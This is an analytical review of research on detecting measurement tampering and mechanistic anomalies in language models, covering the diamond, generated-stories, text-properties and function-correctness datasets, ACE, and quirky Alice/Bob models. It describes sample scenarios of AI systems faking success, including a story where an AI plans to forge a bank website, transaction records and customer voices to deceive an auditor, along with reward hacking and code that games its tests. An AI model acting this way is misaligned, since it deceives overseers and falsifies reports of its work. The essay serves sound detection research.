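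The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the techniques come to the ceiling, which is the score of a linear probe trained on the true labels. Its results section says that no technique comes close, but its summary of the datasets says that four do, and its discussion agrees with the summary. The scores above limit how large this disagreement can be, because the ceiling cannot exceed 1 and the best technique is therefore at most 0.07 below it. The paper also calls the task easy for a model trained on the true labels, which suggests that the ceiling is near 1.

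Suppose the ceiling was 0.99. One could fairly call a technique at 0.93 close to it, because the difference is only 0.06, or far from it, because the technique puts the fake first in 7 pairs out of 100 instead of 1. The share of the gap recovered would also depend on the baseline, and would be 79% if the best baseline had scored 0.70 but 57% if it had scored 0.85. So the conflict remains, although on either reading the techniques made some errors that a detector with the true labels would have avoided. The ceiling also depended on the learning rate. The probe trained on true labels did better at 16 times the usual rate, even though its training loss was no lower.

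Roger and colleagues used the true labels to decide which techniques to include in the main part of the paper, though not to tune the training settings. They put several variations that failed in the appendices or a footnote. A technique selected this way will look somewhat better than it would on fresh data, and nobody selected the baselines this way. The lead is therefore probably slightly inflated, though luck alone is unlikely to explain all of it across eight variants of the dataset.

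### A baseline that was almost there

One half of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90 on its own. It trains the model to predict whether all sensors pass, using every example except the untrusted ones on which all sensors pass.

At least one sensor has failed in each remaining untrusted example, and on this dataset that almost always means the diamond is gone. The model therefore trains on about 15,000 examples with practically no wrong labels: 5,000 trusted ones and 10,000 untrusted negatives. This is ordinary supervised learning. It assumes that a failed sensor means a failed outcome, but it makes no assumptions about traces of tampering or how the model computes its predictions.

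If we count it as a simple baseline, the best specialised technique leads by about 0.03, or by 0.05 using the figure Daniels and colleagues cite. Much of the reported lead over the two original baselines would then come from using the untrusted negatives, which the trusted-set baseline ignores. The other baseline uses them, but it also trains on 2,000 fakes labelled as successes.

The specialised probes might have had a different unfair advantage, because they start from a measurement predictor that has already seen the untrusted data. Roger and colleagues tried giving the trusted-set baseline the same start by training it on untrusted examples and then on trusted ones, but it did only slightly better than when it started from the original pretrained model. So exposure to the untrusted data explains little of the probes' advantage, which came from a training target that made good use of that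 data.

### What the detectors learned

Roger and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the model's knowledge of Python. They replaced keywords, symbols and common words from the templates with randomly assigned single letters, and removed the program's standard opening, which defines the diamond and the rules for shine. The predictor's AUROC for whether all sensors pass fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the scores for detecting fakes were much the same.

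They took this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns unrelated to their prior knowledge of code. Twenty-five thousand programs built from about a hundred templates are probably enough for a model to learn by example what each template does to each sensor. Detectors can still use knowledge acquired this way, but it limits what the result shows about stronger systems. The hope for those systems is that a model already understands the situation and a detector can draw on that understanding, whereas here the model may have learned the patterns of one program generator.

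A detector could exploit those habits directly. For example, the template that rewires the hardness meter can appear in both botched and perfect swaps. A probe trained to recognise botched swaps could learn a list of suspicious templates and then find the same templates in the perfect swaps, without learning a general concept of interference.

The results on held-out templates suggest that the detectors did not simply memorise particular templates. Each variant leaves out a quarter of the hard templates, so Roger and colleagues could score the detectors on programs that contained the missing ones, and on programs that used only those. The scores were similar to the ordinary ones, and memorisation should have made them worse. But the same people wrote all 76 hard templates around the same few tricks, such as adding a decoy or overwriting a sensor. A new kind of trick invented by an AI system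 would be a harder test than a new template for an old trick.

Roger and colleagues repeated the experiment with three small general-purpose models from the Pythia family, which had 70 to 410 million parameters and had seen less code. These models predicted the sensors less well, the ceiling dropped considerably, and the techniques' scores fell with it. The scores also varied widely depending on which templates were missing from the training data, so using only one of the eight variants could easily have given a misleading picture of how well a technique generalises.

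### Stories about making money

In the second dataset, each example is a story in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. GPT-4 wrote the stories from prompts that combined a profit target, a time limit, a line of business, the system's strengths and weaknesses, and various style instructions. Every story ends after the plan, without giving its outcome.

An auditor then checks the company's money in three ways: by looking at the bank's website, by calling the bank, and by going through the transactions and contacting the customers involved. GPT-4 also supplies the measurements by predicting what the auditor would find. A measurement counts as a success only if the profit appears to be there and the auditor notices nothing suspicious. For the ground truth, GPT-4 is asked separately whether the account really contains enough money.

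In one published real positive, a supercomputer called Argos has two years to make a billion dollars. It proposes to patent discoveries in quantum computing, biogenetics and renewable energy, and says each idea will need a lot of market research. GPT-4 judged that Argos would succeed. In the fake positive, a system called Quantum has two months to make five billion dollars and decides to fake the result. It plans to copy the bank's website, email the auditor the new address, forge transaction records, and give each invented customer a synthetic voice in case the auditor calls.

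The ground-truth labels in this dataset are GPT-4's predictions of how a fictional story would continue. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions might not be reasonable, and a reader might well doubt, for example, that Argos would earn its billion. This limitation matters less for comparing detectors, as long as the labels follow a pattern that a model can learn. The near-perfect ceiling suggests that they do.

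The generated stories dataset was made difficult on purpose. Trusted stories are always in very plain English, so they look unlike most of the untrusted ones. In the untrusted stories, a system often makes money by hacking, forgery or identity theft, which sounds like tampering even if the profit is real. In other untrusted stories, a group of hackers tries to convince the auditor that the system has failed. A detector that only looks for words associated with deception will therefore flag some real successes.

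The generated stories dataset is much smaller than the diamond one. It has 3,825 training examples, of which 11% are trusted, 16% are real positives and 13% are fakes. The validation set has 675 examples in the same proportions, so it contains about 88 fakes. The measurement predictor was Pythia-1.4B, a general-purpose model with 1.4 billion parameters.

On the generated stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, followed by dirtiness probing and probing after concept erasure. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Daniels and colleagues cite 0.86 for the best technique. The ceiling is close to 1, so the gap is well over 0.1, which fits their description in the results and in the summary of the datasets. They write that techniques almost match the ceiling only in the discussion, in a sentence that covers both the diamond and stories datasets, and that claim is hard to defend for the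 stories.

### Why some detectors preferred the fakes

On the generated stories, the simple baselines either failed to separate real from fake positives or ranked the fake ones higher. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so some feature that indicates success in the trusted stories was more common in the fake positives than in the real ones.

Roger and colleagues did not identify the feature, but the prompts suggest a candidate. Trusted stories contain no deception, so the outcome depends on things like the system's ability, the soundness of its plan and how much it has to earn. The published examples include a system slightly bad at its chosen field, a plan with serious flaws, and a robust strategy for making a thousand dollars. A detector could naturally learn from these that a capable system with a thorough plan reaches its target. Quantum's plan is far more thorough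 than Argos's, so such a detector would rank Quantum's forged billions above Argos's real billion.

If this is right, the baseline's failure is informative about the setting in general, not just this collection of stories. Competence helps an AI system both to succeed and to fake success, and a detector trained only on examples without cheating gets no training signal for distinguishing real success from faked success.

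Labelling inconsistent stories as suspicious trains a probe to respond to deception, however well planned it is. In some of these stories, a system's fake website convinces the auditor but its fake phone call does not. The labels are rather crude, because measurements can also disagree when hackers try to make the system look like a failure or when an honest business keeps poor records. Roger and colleagues tried refining the labels by asking GPT-4 whether the auditor would see strong evidence of tampering, and by ignoring disagreements that could have an innocent cause. Neither change made a significant difference.

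### Three variations on the stories

Roger and colleagues also made three variants of the stories dataset. The first removes the plain English from the trusted stories. Dirtiness probing and probing for evidence of tampering still worked reasonably well on it.

The second is an easy version. Hacking for profit is rare in these stories, and no outsiders interfere with the audit. A story counts as trusted if it contains none of 14 words, among them "hack", "phish", "fake", "trick" and "auditor". Both techniques solved this version completely, as far as the validation set could show, so we can't use it to judge which is better. The definition of trust may also have made the task easier. Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, and here the untrusted ones are exactly those that contain at least one of the listed words, which one would expect in a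 story about deceiving an auditor. A detector that counted those words might have done very well, but the comparison did not include one.

For the third version, Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering then stopped working, because the probe could learn an easy feature from the added text, "the auditor will find evidence", which is absent when tampering succeeds. Training a whole model from scratch on the same labels worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. Roger and colleagues presume that learning to predict the measurements had already made the predictor attend to whether evidence would turn up.

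They acknowledge that no real plan would come with such a passage. But a capable system might well work out for itself whether an overseer would notice something, particularly if it has learned to predict what overseers see. The probe could then rely on that judgement. The original stories did not expose this weakness in the technique, so a high score on them does not rule it out.

### Asking a capable model instead

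On the stories, prompting GPT-4 with the question that produced the truth labels would score close to 1 by construction. For the diamond programs, running the code and looking in the list gives the answer without a language model.

Roger and colleagues excluded prompting because they had in mind cases where a model understands more than people do, but nothing in the stories is beyond human understanding. Quantum explains its whole scheme in the first person. Winning on this dataset therefore shows that a technique can get an answer from a small model without labels, but not that it can find tampering where a direct question would fail.

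*RH-Detect* (2026) gives some idea of how well direct questions now work on related problems. The benchmark compares prompted models as detectors of reward hacking, the wider practice of earning a reward without doing the intended task. The three best models, from the Qwen, Gemini and Grok families, each reached an AUROC of 0.96. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the six, reached 0.817 and flagged 35% of the innocent examples at the standard threshold. The four stronger detectors were nearly perfect on reward tampering but did worst on a small group of cases in which a system exploits its environment.

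These scores are not comparable with the Real vs Fake AUROCs above, because they combine several kinds of reward hacking from several sources. *RH-Detect* also warns that combining sources can inflate a detector's score, since the detector may gain credit for ranking easy positives from one source above easy negatives from another. Even so, a prompted model is now a strong competitor on tampering that people can understand. A benchmark that omits this baseline needs a justification for treating its examples as representative of tampering that people can't understand.

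### The later comparison with ACE

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, their method with two disagreeing classifiers, on the diamond and stories datasets. They compared it with DivDis, both simple baselines, and probing for evidence of tampering. They used CodeGen 350M for the diamond programs, as in 2023, and Pythia-1B for the stories, which is slightly smaller than the model used in 2023. They averaged every score over eight random seeds.

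Probing for evidence of tampering again scored highest, with 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond data. On the stories, it scored lower than the probe but substantially higher than the baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, mainly on the stories.

ACE's close second place understates its performance because, unlike the probe, it doesn't use the sensor readings from the 3,000 inconsistent programs. ACE assumed that 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes, which was exactly right for the diamond programs and safely low for the stories, where the share was about 15%.

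The probe's scores are puzzling because the same technique had earlier scored about 0.95 and 0.86 on the same two datasets. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from small differences between the measurement predictors, caused by random initialisation and the order of the training data, but they allow that there may be a more substantial cause. They caution against comparing their numbers directly with the earlier ones.

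The score on the stories rose by 0.10 between the two papers, although the later predictor was smaller. If randomness in training the predictor can cause that, then a difference of 0.05 between two techniques that read the same predictor may be due more to that predictor than to the techniques. Averaging over eight seeds helps only if a new predictor is trained for each seed. The error bars for the 2023 stories don't cover this variation, because they come from resampling the examples. If the cause was something else, such as an unnoticed difference in the training procedure, then the older scores understate what the technique can do. Either way, the order of the detectors is more trustworthy than the distances between them, and the probe came first in both studies, ahead of the simple baselines.

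### What a score of 0.985 leaves to measure

On the diamond data, a perfect technique would improve on the best existing score by only 0.015, but the problem may still be unsolved for practical purposes. If a detector must let through no more than 5% of fakes, and the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, one can calculate how many genuine successes it would reject.

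| Real vs Fake AUROC | Example | Genuine successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Probing for evidence, stories, 2023, as cited by Daniels and colleagues | 55% |
| 0.93 | Probing for evidence, diamond, as reported by Roger and colleagues | 33% |
| 0.961 | Probing for evidence, stories, Daniels and colleagues | 20% |
| 0.975 | Lowest score within 0.01 of the best on diamond | 13% |
| 0.985 | Probing for evidence, diamond, Daniels and colleagues | 8% |

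Setting such a threshold doesn't require labels, at least on the diamond data. When Roger and colleagues aimed to let through 5% of fakes by fitting two bell curves to the scores, their two best techniques let through 3.8% and 3.5%. As the last column shows, an AUROC difference of 0.01 near the top of the scale, which looks like a tie, could mean rejecting 13% of genuine successes instead of 8%. ACE and the probe may therefore still differ in ways worth finding, but the AUROC compresses those differences into a range where ordinary variation between training runs could hide them. The number of genuine successes lost at a fixed rate of missed fakes would be more informative, provided the validation set has enough fakes to estimate it.

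Both datasets can still separate a good specialised technique from the original baselines, but they are much less suited to ranking the good techniques against one another. The third version of the stories shows a more promising way to rank them, which is to change the data so that a technique's assumption fails. For example, removing the inconsistent examples from the diamond training set would leave probing for evidence of tampering with nothing to label as suspicious, while ACE could still work as before. Roger and colleagues also point out that nothing in their fixed datasets tries to evade the detector. They propose training an AI system that benefits from avoiding actions likely to be flagged. A technique that scores 0.985 on programs written in advance could do far worse against such a system.

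## Text properties and function correctness: a negative result with several explanations

In the other two datasets that Roger and colleagues built, failed tampering leaves no clear traces. Probing for evidence of tampering still beat the simple baselines on the text properties dataset, but no specialised technique beat them on the function correctness dataset. That failure has several possible explanations, with different implications for the techniques.

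### Text edited under conditions

Each input in the text properties dataset contains a passage from the web and a numbered list of conditions. If the passage meets a condition, a language model makes the edits listed next to that condition. Only the last condition matters. It varies from input to input but always calls for the same three edits: expressions of joy, several confident predictions about the future, and a disguised reference to a movie.

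The task is to detect whether the passage meets the last condition, with GPT-4's answer as the ground truth. The measurements are GPT-4's labels for whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a movie.

In one real positive, the passage is a set of forum comments about website software. It has more than ten full stops, which meets the last condition, so the three edits are made and all three measurements are positive. In a fake positive, the passage is a patent for a device that swirls air inside an engine. It doesn't contain an example, so it fails the last condition. But its technical tone triggers the addition of "hopeful and happy anticipation", its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action movie, so all three measurements are still positive.

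Roger and colleagues wanted this odd arrangement to share two features with real tampering. First, three separate edits have to coincide, each fooling one measurement. Second, the imitations differ from the genuine edits, so a model that predicts the edited text well should have to represent the two kinds separately. The researchers call the dataset "very artificial and convoluted" and warn that part of their rationale might stop making sense.

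The dataset uses 50 handwritten conditions and 77 handwritten edits. Each genuine edit has five imitations, which never appear in trusted inputs. Of the 5,313 training examples, 25% are trusted, 20% are real positives and only 2%, or about 106, are fake positives, even after the share of examples with tampering had been roughly doubled. The validation set has 1,475 examples, of which 22% are real positives and 21% are fake positives. With so few examples, chance alone can shift an AUROC by about 0.02, so a gap of a few hundredths between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

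The measurement predictor was MPT-7B, a general-purpose model and the largest predictor used for any of the four datasets. Its AUROC was still only 0.84 for individual measurements and 0.75 for whether all three indicate success. Dirtiness probing and probing for evidence of tampering both scored above chance and the simple baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines notably but fell far short of the ceiling set by a linear probe trained on the true labels. Exclusion fine-tuning did not work.

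Roger and colleagues do not list probing after concept erasure among the successes, possibly because fakes are rare. Only one in eleven untrusted positives is fake, compared with one in five in the diamond data. In the earlier two-coordinate example, lowering the share of fakes by that much cuts the distance between real positives and negatives after erasure from 0.16 to 0.07.

### Programs that pass their tests but are wrong

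In the function correctness dataset, each input consists of a programming problem, five to ten test cases, and a function meant to solve the problem. The measurements are the test results, and the ground truth is whether the function is correct. In a simplified example, the problem is to add two numbers, and the tests check that `add(1, 1)` gives 2 and `add(2, 2)` gives 4. A function that returns `2 * x` passes both tests but is wrong whenever the two numbers differ.

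Nearly 11,000 of the problems come from two existing collections, APPS and MBPP, and AI models generated another 38,215 easier ones. The correct functions are either the collections' own solutions or programs by GPT-4, which Roger and colleagues estimate to be wrong less than 5% of the time. A model wrote the incorrect functions, which were meant to fail some tests but not all, for instance by mishandling an edge case. A fake positive is a function whose flaw the listed tests missed.

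The training set has 113,560 examples, of which 10% are trusted, and 80% of the trusted examples are correct. Among the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 5% (about 5,100) are fake positives, 10% fail every test and 45% fail only some tests. The validation set has 11,706 examples, and 40% are fake positives, so sampling noise matters much less here than for text properties.

The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer. Roger and colleagues discarded any short function that was wrong but passed at least one test.

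The test results were very hard to predict. Even a fine-tuned CodeGen model with 16 billion parameters did poorly when it had only the APPS and MBPP problems to learn from, so most of the data come from the easier AI-generated problems. The predictor used for the main results, CodeGen 2B, had an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests and 0.80 for whether all tests pass. An appendix lists 0.82 and 0.73 for the same model, with no explanation for the difference. Both AUROCs for individual tests are lower than those of the predictors for the other three datasets.

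Both exclusion fine-tuning and the probing techniques did worse than the simple baselines, which surprised Roger and colleagues. The failure is hard to blame on an unrealistic dataset, because they considered function correctness the only one of the four datasets close to a problem practitioners would soon face, except that the model is shown the tests. They considered the diamond data, where four techniques succeeded, the least realistic.

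### Whether there was room to improve

The paper gives two different impressions of the ceiling. According to the results section, prediction of the ground truth was "very low", which was a main reason every detector scored poorly. The summary table shows a large gap between the simple baselines and a probe trained on the true labels, and no technique significantly narrowed it.

Both statements can be true. For example, if the best baseline scored 0.60 and the probe trained on true labels scored 0.75, the ceiling would be low but there would still be a gap of 0.15. If the probe scored only 0.63, however, the summary table is wrong and there was almost no room for improvement. The table is probably the better guide because it compares two named quantities, while the results section describes a general level. A substantial gap therefore probably existed.

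Wrong labels are unlikely to explain a very low ceiling. If one in twenty functions labelled correct were wrong, a perfect detector would rank those functions no higher than the fakes, and its AUROC would fall from 1 to about 0.975.

A low ceiling limits how well any detector can do, but it also can't explain why the specialised techniques did worse than the baselines. If the headroom was large, the failure is more serious, because a linear probe given the true labels could find useful information in the predictor's activations that the specialised techniques could not find without those labels.

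### Which datasets contain the assumed structure

Roger and colleagues also judged whether each dataset has the two regularities that motivate their techniques, namely that failed tampering leaves traces and that genuine agreement between measurements has a shared cause. The table shows their judgements next to the results.

| Dataset | Traces of failed tampering? | Shared cause? | Predictor AUROC (individual / all) | Probing for evidence against baselines | Exclusion fine-tuning |
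|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Yes, but less realistic | Yes | 0.97 / 0.93 | Better | Worked |
| Generated stories | Yes | Yes | 0.92 / 0.91 | Better | Failed |
| Text properties | No | Yes | 0.84 / 0.75 | Better | Failed |
| Function correctness | No | Unclear | 0.77 / 0.80 | Worse | Failed |

In the diamond programs and the stories, measurements rarely or never disagree for reasons other than tampering. In text properties, they often disagree by chance, because a passage may trigger one imitation edit but not the others. In function correctness, an honest mistake can make some tests fail while others pass.

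These judgements don't predict the results very well. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on text properties, even though its assumption is supposed to be false there, and exclusion fine-tuning failed on the stories and on text properties, where its assumption is supposed to hold.

The first mismatch suggests that the assumption is stricter than it needs to be. The probe learns to recognise examples on which the measurements disagree, and it works if fake positives share some feature with those examples, even if that feature doesn't come from suspicious behaviour. In text properties, a passage with one imitation edit and a passage with three have something in common, even if both arose by chance.

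### A predictor that is often wrong

A probe can find only what the predictor represents, and the predictor's AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests means it is often wrong about what a function will do. Roger and colleagues gave this poor prediction as another main reason for the low scores.

Poor prediction might also explain the methods' ranking. Fine-tuning on the trusted set doesn't use the predictor, so poor prediction can't hurt it. The other baseline, the predictor's confidence, could even benefit. A model that can't reliably predict what `2 * x` returns on each test has to rely on whether the function looks right for the problem, which is close to what the detector should judge. If this explanation is correct, a better predictor should raise the probes' scores and lower the confidence baseline's.

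Results on the other datasets suggest that poor prediction doesn't fully explain the negative result. On text properties, the predictor's AUROC for all measurements together was 0.75, lower than the main figure of 0.80 on function correctness, yet two probes still beat the baselines. On the diamond data, the smallest Pythia model had an AUROC of only 0.87, and Roger and colleagues describe the Pythia results as similar to those with CodeGen, though with lower scores overall.

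One could settle the question by training increasingly accurate predictors on the same function data and comparing each detector's score with the predictor's accuracy. Roger and colleagues ran the detectors with two sizes of CodeGen, but report prediction accuracy only for the larger one. Code models have improved so much since 2023 that the full experiment should now be easy.

### Predicting the tests without judging the function

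To predict whether `2 * x` passes the test `add(2, 2) == 4`, a model only has to compute that the function returns 4, which it can do without representing the function's purpose. Roger and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the predictor checks for errors only in the lines of code that a given test uses. The predictor might then never compute whether the function as a whole is correct, so its activations would not contain the information that the probes are meant to detect.

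In that case, a linear probe trained on the true labels should do badly, while fine-tuning the whole network on the same labels could do much better, because the network could learn to judge correctness during training. The large gap in the summary table counts against the extreme version of this explanation, because if a linear probe clearly beat the baselines, the activations contained at least some information about correctness.

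A more direct check would be to train a new predictor without the problem descriptions. If it predicted the test results equally well, the original predictor didn't need to compare the function with its purpose. This check isn't perfect, because the tests also give strong hints about what the function should do.

One could also hide the tests from the predictor. Roger and colleagues included them so that it could predict which wrong functions would pass, although they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Without the tests, the predictor's best guess would depend on whether the function was correct. But it would then be less confident about wrong functions, and its confidence alone would be a good detector. So hiding the tests might make the dataset easier for a simple baseline without making it a better test of the specialised techniques.

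### Honest bugs

Roger and colleagues emphasise that disagreement between tests is not strong evidence of tampering here, because ordinary bugs cause it. Probing for evidence of tampering labels about 46,000 functions with such bugs as suspicious, although none involves tampering.

This is true, but it's a weaker excuse than it seems, because the detector's score depends on whether the function is correct, and a function that fails some of its tests is almost certainly incorrect. The same `2 * x` function would be an inconsistent example if the tests were `add(1, 1)` and `add(1, 2)`, and a fake positive if they were `add(1, 1)` and `add(2, 2)`. A probe that learned to recognise functions that work on only some inputs would be an excellent detector, whatever the cause of the bug.

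Honest bugs can therefore explain the failure only in combination with something else. For example, if the predictor checks each listed test separately, it might represent "one of these tests will fail" but not "this function has a flaw". Fake positives lack the first feature, so a probe that relied on it would miss them.

One could test whether deliberate interference matters by replacing the accidental bugs with attempts to cheat the tests. Some functions could recognise the listed test inputs and return stored answers, while others could try this but still fail a few tests. If probing for evidence of tampering then beat the baselines with an equally accurate predictor, the lack of such evidence in the original data probably caused the negative result. The reverse experiment would be easy to run on the diamond data. One could make a sensor fail at random in some programs where the diamond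 is safe, and see whether the probe still beats the baselines.

### Trusted functions of four lines or fewer

Because of how the trusted set is defined, every example labelled clean when probing for evidence of tampering has at most four lines, and every example labelled suspicious has at least five. A probe could therefore fit the labels perfectly by detecting length. The same is true of dirtiness probing, which separates trusted positives from untrusted ones. In exclusion fine-tuning, every long function used to train the combined prediction is incorrect, so length is a very useful clue there too.

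Fine-tuning on the trusted set avoids this problem because the correct and incorrect examples in that set are all short, so the model can't separate them by whether they have more than four lines. If this explanation is right, techniques that contrast trusted with untrusted examples should do worse than a baseline that doesn't, and three of the specialised techniques did.

An obvious clue that separates trusted from untrusted inputs can't account for everything. Probing after concept erasure trains its final probe only on trusted examples, as does the plain probe on the trusted set, yet Roger and colleagues report that the baselines did better than the probing techniques in general. Text properties may contain an equally obvious clue. Its inputs include the name of the set of conditions, which is "dirty 4" in one of the published untrusted examples and "dirty 5" in the other. If trusted inputs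 have a different kind of name, a probe could separate the two sets by a single word. Two techniques that contrast the sets still beat the baselines on text properties.

One quick check is whether the detectors' scores on untrusted positives fall as the number of lines rises. A better experiment would draw the trusted set from functions of every length, which is possible because the researchers know which functions are correct. If the specialised techniques then overtook the baselines, the four-line rule caused the negative result.

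The trusted set might also have helped the baseline through a shortcut that Roger and colleagues do not discuss. The correct functions are solutions, while a model deliberately wrote the incorrect ones to fail. If the two differ in style, a detector could learn the difference from short functions and apply it to longer ones. Training the baseline on the functions without the problems or tests would test this. Whether `2 * x` is wrong depends on what it was supposed to do, so if the baseline scored as well without that information, it would be using something other than correctness.

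### Weak techniques

The remaining explanation is that the techniques are not very good. If so, they should also fail on datasets with accurate predictors and the right structure.

Exclusion fine-tuning has already performed poorly on the stories, even though the predictor for them had an AUROC of 0.91 or more and Roger and colleagues judged that they have the structure the technique needs. It succeeded only on the diamond data, where half of the technique did just as well on its own.

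Probing for evidence of tampering has a much better record, with wins on three of four datasets, so its failure on function correctness is more likely due to something particular to that dataset, such as the predictor or the four-line rule. But three datasets by the same team are a small sample. Daniels and colleagues later repeated the comparison only on the diamond and stories datasets, so they rechecked neither the win on text properties nor the loss on function correctness. Their score on the stories also differed from the 2023 score by 0.10, and a shift that large could change the order of detectors on a dataset where all of them score poorly.

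### When "wrong dataset" becomes an excuse

Roger and colleagues could not tell whether to blame realistic problems with the techniques or unrealistic features of the datasets, in particular the missing traces of failed tampering. They considered this only a partial defence of the techniques, which they expected to "seriously fail" in some core cases of measurement tampering anyway.

In principle, a dataset that lacks the structure a technique assumes is an unfair test of it. But someone could explain away any failure like this, since every toy dataset differs from real tampering in many ways. The explanation is worth little if nobody can check for the structure independently of the result.

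Roger and colleagues write that no simple test can confirm that predicting the measurements requires computing the truth first. In a later discussion of weak-to-strong generalisation, members of the team acknowledged that they had not found a definition of measurement tampering precise enough to settle whether a dataset has the right structure. In the same discussion, they treated the failure of Burns and colleagues to find techniques that reliably improve weak-to-strong generalisation as some evidence that robust techniques for it do not exist. They have a reason to treat the two cases differently, since the broader problem doesn't guarantee any particular structure whose absence could explain a failure. Still, this means that a failure counts against the broader research programme more readily than against their own.

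If the missing traces are a reason to exclude function correctness, they are also a reason to exclude text properties, where probing for evidence of tampering succeeded. Probing's record would then be two wins out of two instead of three out of four. The missing traces do little to explain exclusion fine-tuning's results, because two of its three failures were on datasets that supposedly have the structure it needs.

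Poor prediction raises the same issue. Roger and colleagues wanted datasets on which models could predict the measurements accurately and, given the true labels, learn to predict the truth. Both requirements are sensible, but the paper sets no minimum score for either. For the combined prediction, any minimum between 0.81 and 0.91 would have included the diamond and stories datasets and excluded the other two. Anyone choosing a minimum now would know which results it removes, so it would be fair only for new datasets.

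Before running the detectors, researchers would therefore have to set minimum scores for the predictor and for the probe trained on true labels, and agree that a dataset below either minimum counts neither for nor against a technique. They would also have to choose in advance a way to check the structure that doesn't depend on whether the technique succeeds. To check for traces of tampering, people who know the truth could read a sample of inconsistent examples and count how many involve the same kind of interference as the fakes. To check for a shared cause, researchers could find the direction in the activations that best predicts the truth, remove it, and see whether the predictions for all the measurements get worse together. Such a check could show that the structure is missing, but would not prove that it is there.

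Finally, they would have to write down which technique should win on which dataset, and what they would conclude if it lost. They could still do this for function correctness with ACE, the method with two disagreeing classifiers. ACE ignores the untrusted measurements, so missing traces can't explain a failure. If missing traces were the main reason that probing for evidence of tampering lost, ACE has a better chance of beating the baselines on the same data. The experiment should include a version of ACE that starts from the original pretrained model instead of the predictor. If that version also loses, the predictor can't be the whole explanation. ACE's assumed share of fakes would have to be at most 5%, the true share among the untrusted functions, instead of the 10% that Daniels and colleagues used.

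## Quirky language models: a benchmark that one word could solve

The negative result on function correctness may have occurred because the measurement predictor never computed whether a function was correct. Quirky language models reduce this uncertainty because researchers train each model to answer the same questions in two ways. Mallen and Belrose (2023) introduced them in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob.

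In the addition task, the model reads a statement such as "12 + 14 = 26", followed by a name, and answers "True" or "False". Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so when the name is Bob, the model should reject 26 and accept 36. If the statement is "12 + 14 = 50", correct addition and Bob's rule both give "False", although Bob's rule does so for a bad reason. The answer then doesn't show which rule the model used, which makes this a natural exercise for mechanistic anomaly detection.

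These datasets contain no measurements, but the set-up is otherwise similar. The trusted set consists of easy Alice prompts, and the detector has to separate hard Alice prompts from hard Bob prompts. The AUROC measures how reliably Bob prompts get higher anomaly scores than Alice prompts.

The first quirky models answered only mathematical questions, and Mallen and Belrose's anomaly detector scored above 0.99 on them. The collection later grew to include subjects such as geography and science. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the project, reports that the detector averaged 0.95 on the larger collection, and close to 0.99 on the models that had learned the quirk strongly.

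### The name in the prompt

To build the detector, EleutherAI trained probes at every layer to predict the model's answers on easy Alice prompts. For a new prompt, the detector measured how unusual the probes' combined predictions were.

However, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A program that searches the prompt for "Alice" would score 1 without looking at the model, beating the detector's 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe this as a weakness of the original data. Their detectors didn't read the text directly, but the researchers found that probes could detect the name from the activations.

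EleutherAI fixed the benchmark by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted prompts use only the first four Alice-like names and come from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts use the last twelve names of each kind and come from the hardest quarter. Every test name is therefore new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates Bob. The model was fine-tuned on all 32 names and all levels of difficulty.

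The early detector did significantly worse with extra names. EleutherAI had expected little difference, since a good probe for the model's answer should ignore the name. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison with a simpler detector. Extra names did not improve its scores on any dataset except modular addition, and on many datasets the scores fell a lot.

Johnston and colleagues think this supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors had relied on the name. They are probably right, but the repair also changed the model. Learning that 16 names belong together is harder than learning one, so a model trained on the new data may switch less cleanly between the two rules, which would also make Bob harder to detect. To help separate the two explanations, one could fit a detector on the new model with a single Alice-like name, then test it with that name and a single Bob-like one.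 If the scores recovered, reliance on the name was the main cause.

The original version has remained in use. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a detector that slightly perturbs the model's weights many times and checks whether the model's loss on a new prompt rises and falls with its loss on trusted prompts. They tested it on the original addition task, with only Alice in the trusted set and no change in difficulty. It scored 1.0, and they concluded that it captures the separate internal mechanisms behind the two characters. It may well do so, but this result can't show that, because a search for the word "Alice" would also have scored 1.0.

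### Distance from the trusted prompts

The simplest strong detector in EleutherAI's comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance. It records a layer's activations for all trusted prompts and computes their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how they vary together. For a new prompt with activations x, the distance is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose the layer has just two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted prompts, and a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes

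D² = (x₁² − 1.6 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

A prompt at (2, 2) has D² = 1.6/0.36, so its distance is 2.1, while a prompt at (1, −1) has D² = 3.6/0.36, so its distance is 3.2. The prompt at (1, −1) gets the higher anomaly score even though it is half as far from the average in ordinary distance, because the two activations usually rise and fall together on trusted prompts and here they have moved in opposite directions.

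The detector computes such a distance at every layer and combines the results. It requires no assumptions about Bob or his rules, so it is a simple baseline in the sense used so far. But any unfamiliar pattern raises the score, even one caused by a harder question.

EleutherAI's plots for the population task, which asks whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, show this difficulty. In a middle layer, Alice and Bob prompts separate along the direction in which the activations vary most. Along the next direction, the hard Alice prompts separate from the easy ones used for fitting. Large cities count as easy in this task, so EleutherAI suggests that this direction may track city size. A detector has to react to the difference between Alice and Bob and tolerate the difference between easy and hard, without labels that show which one matters.

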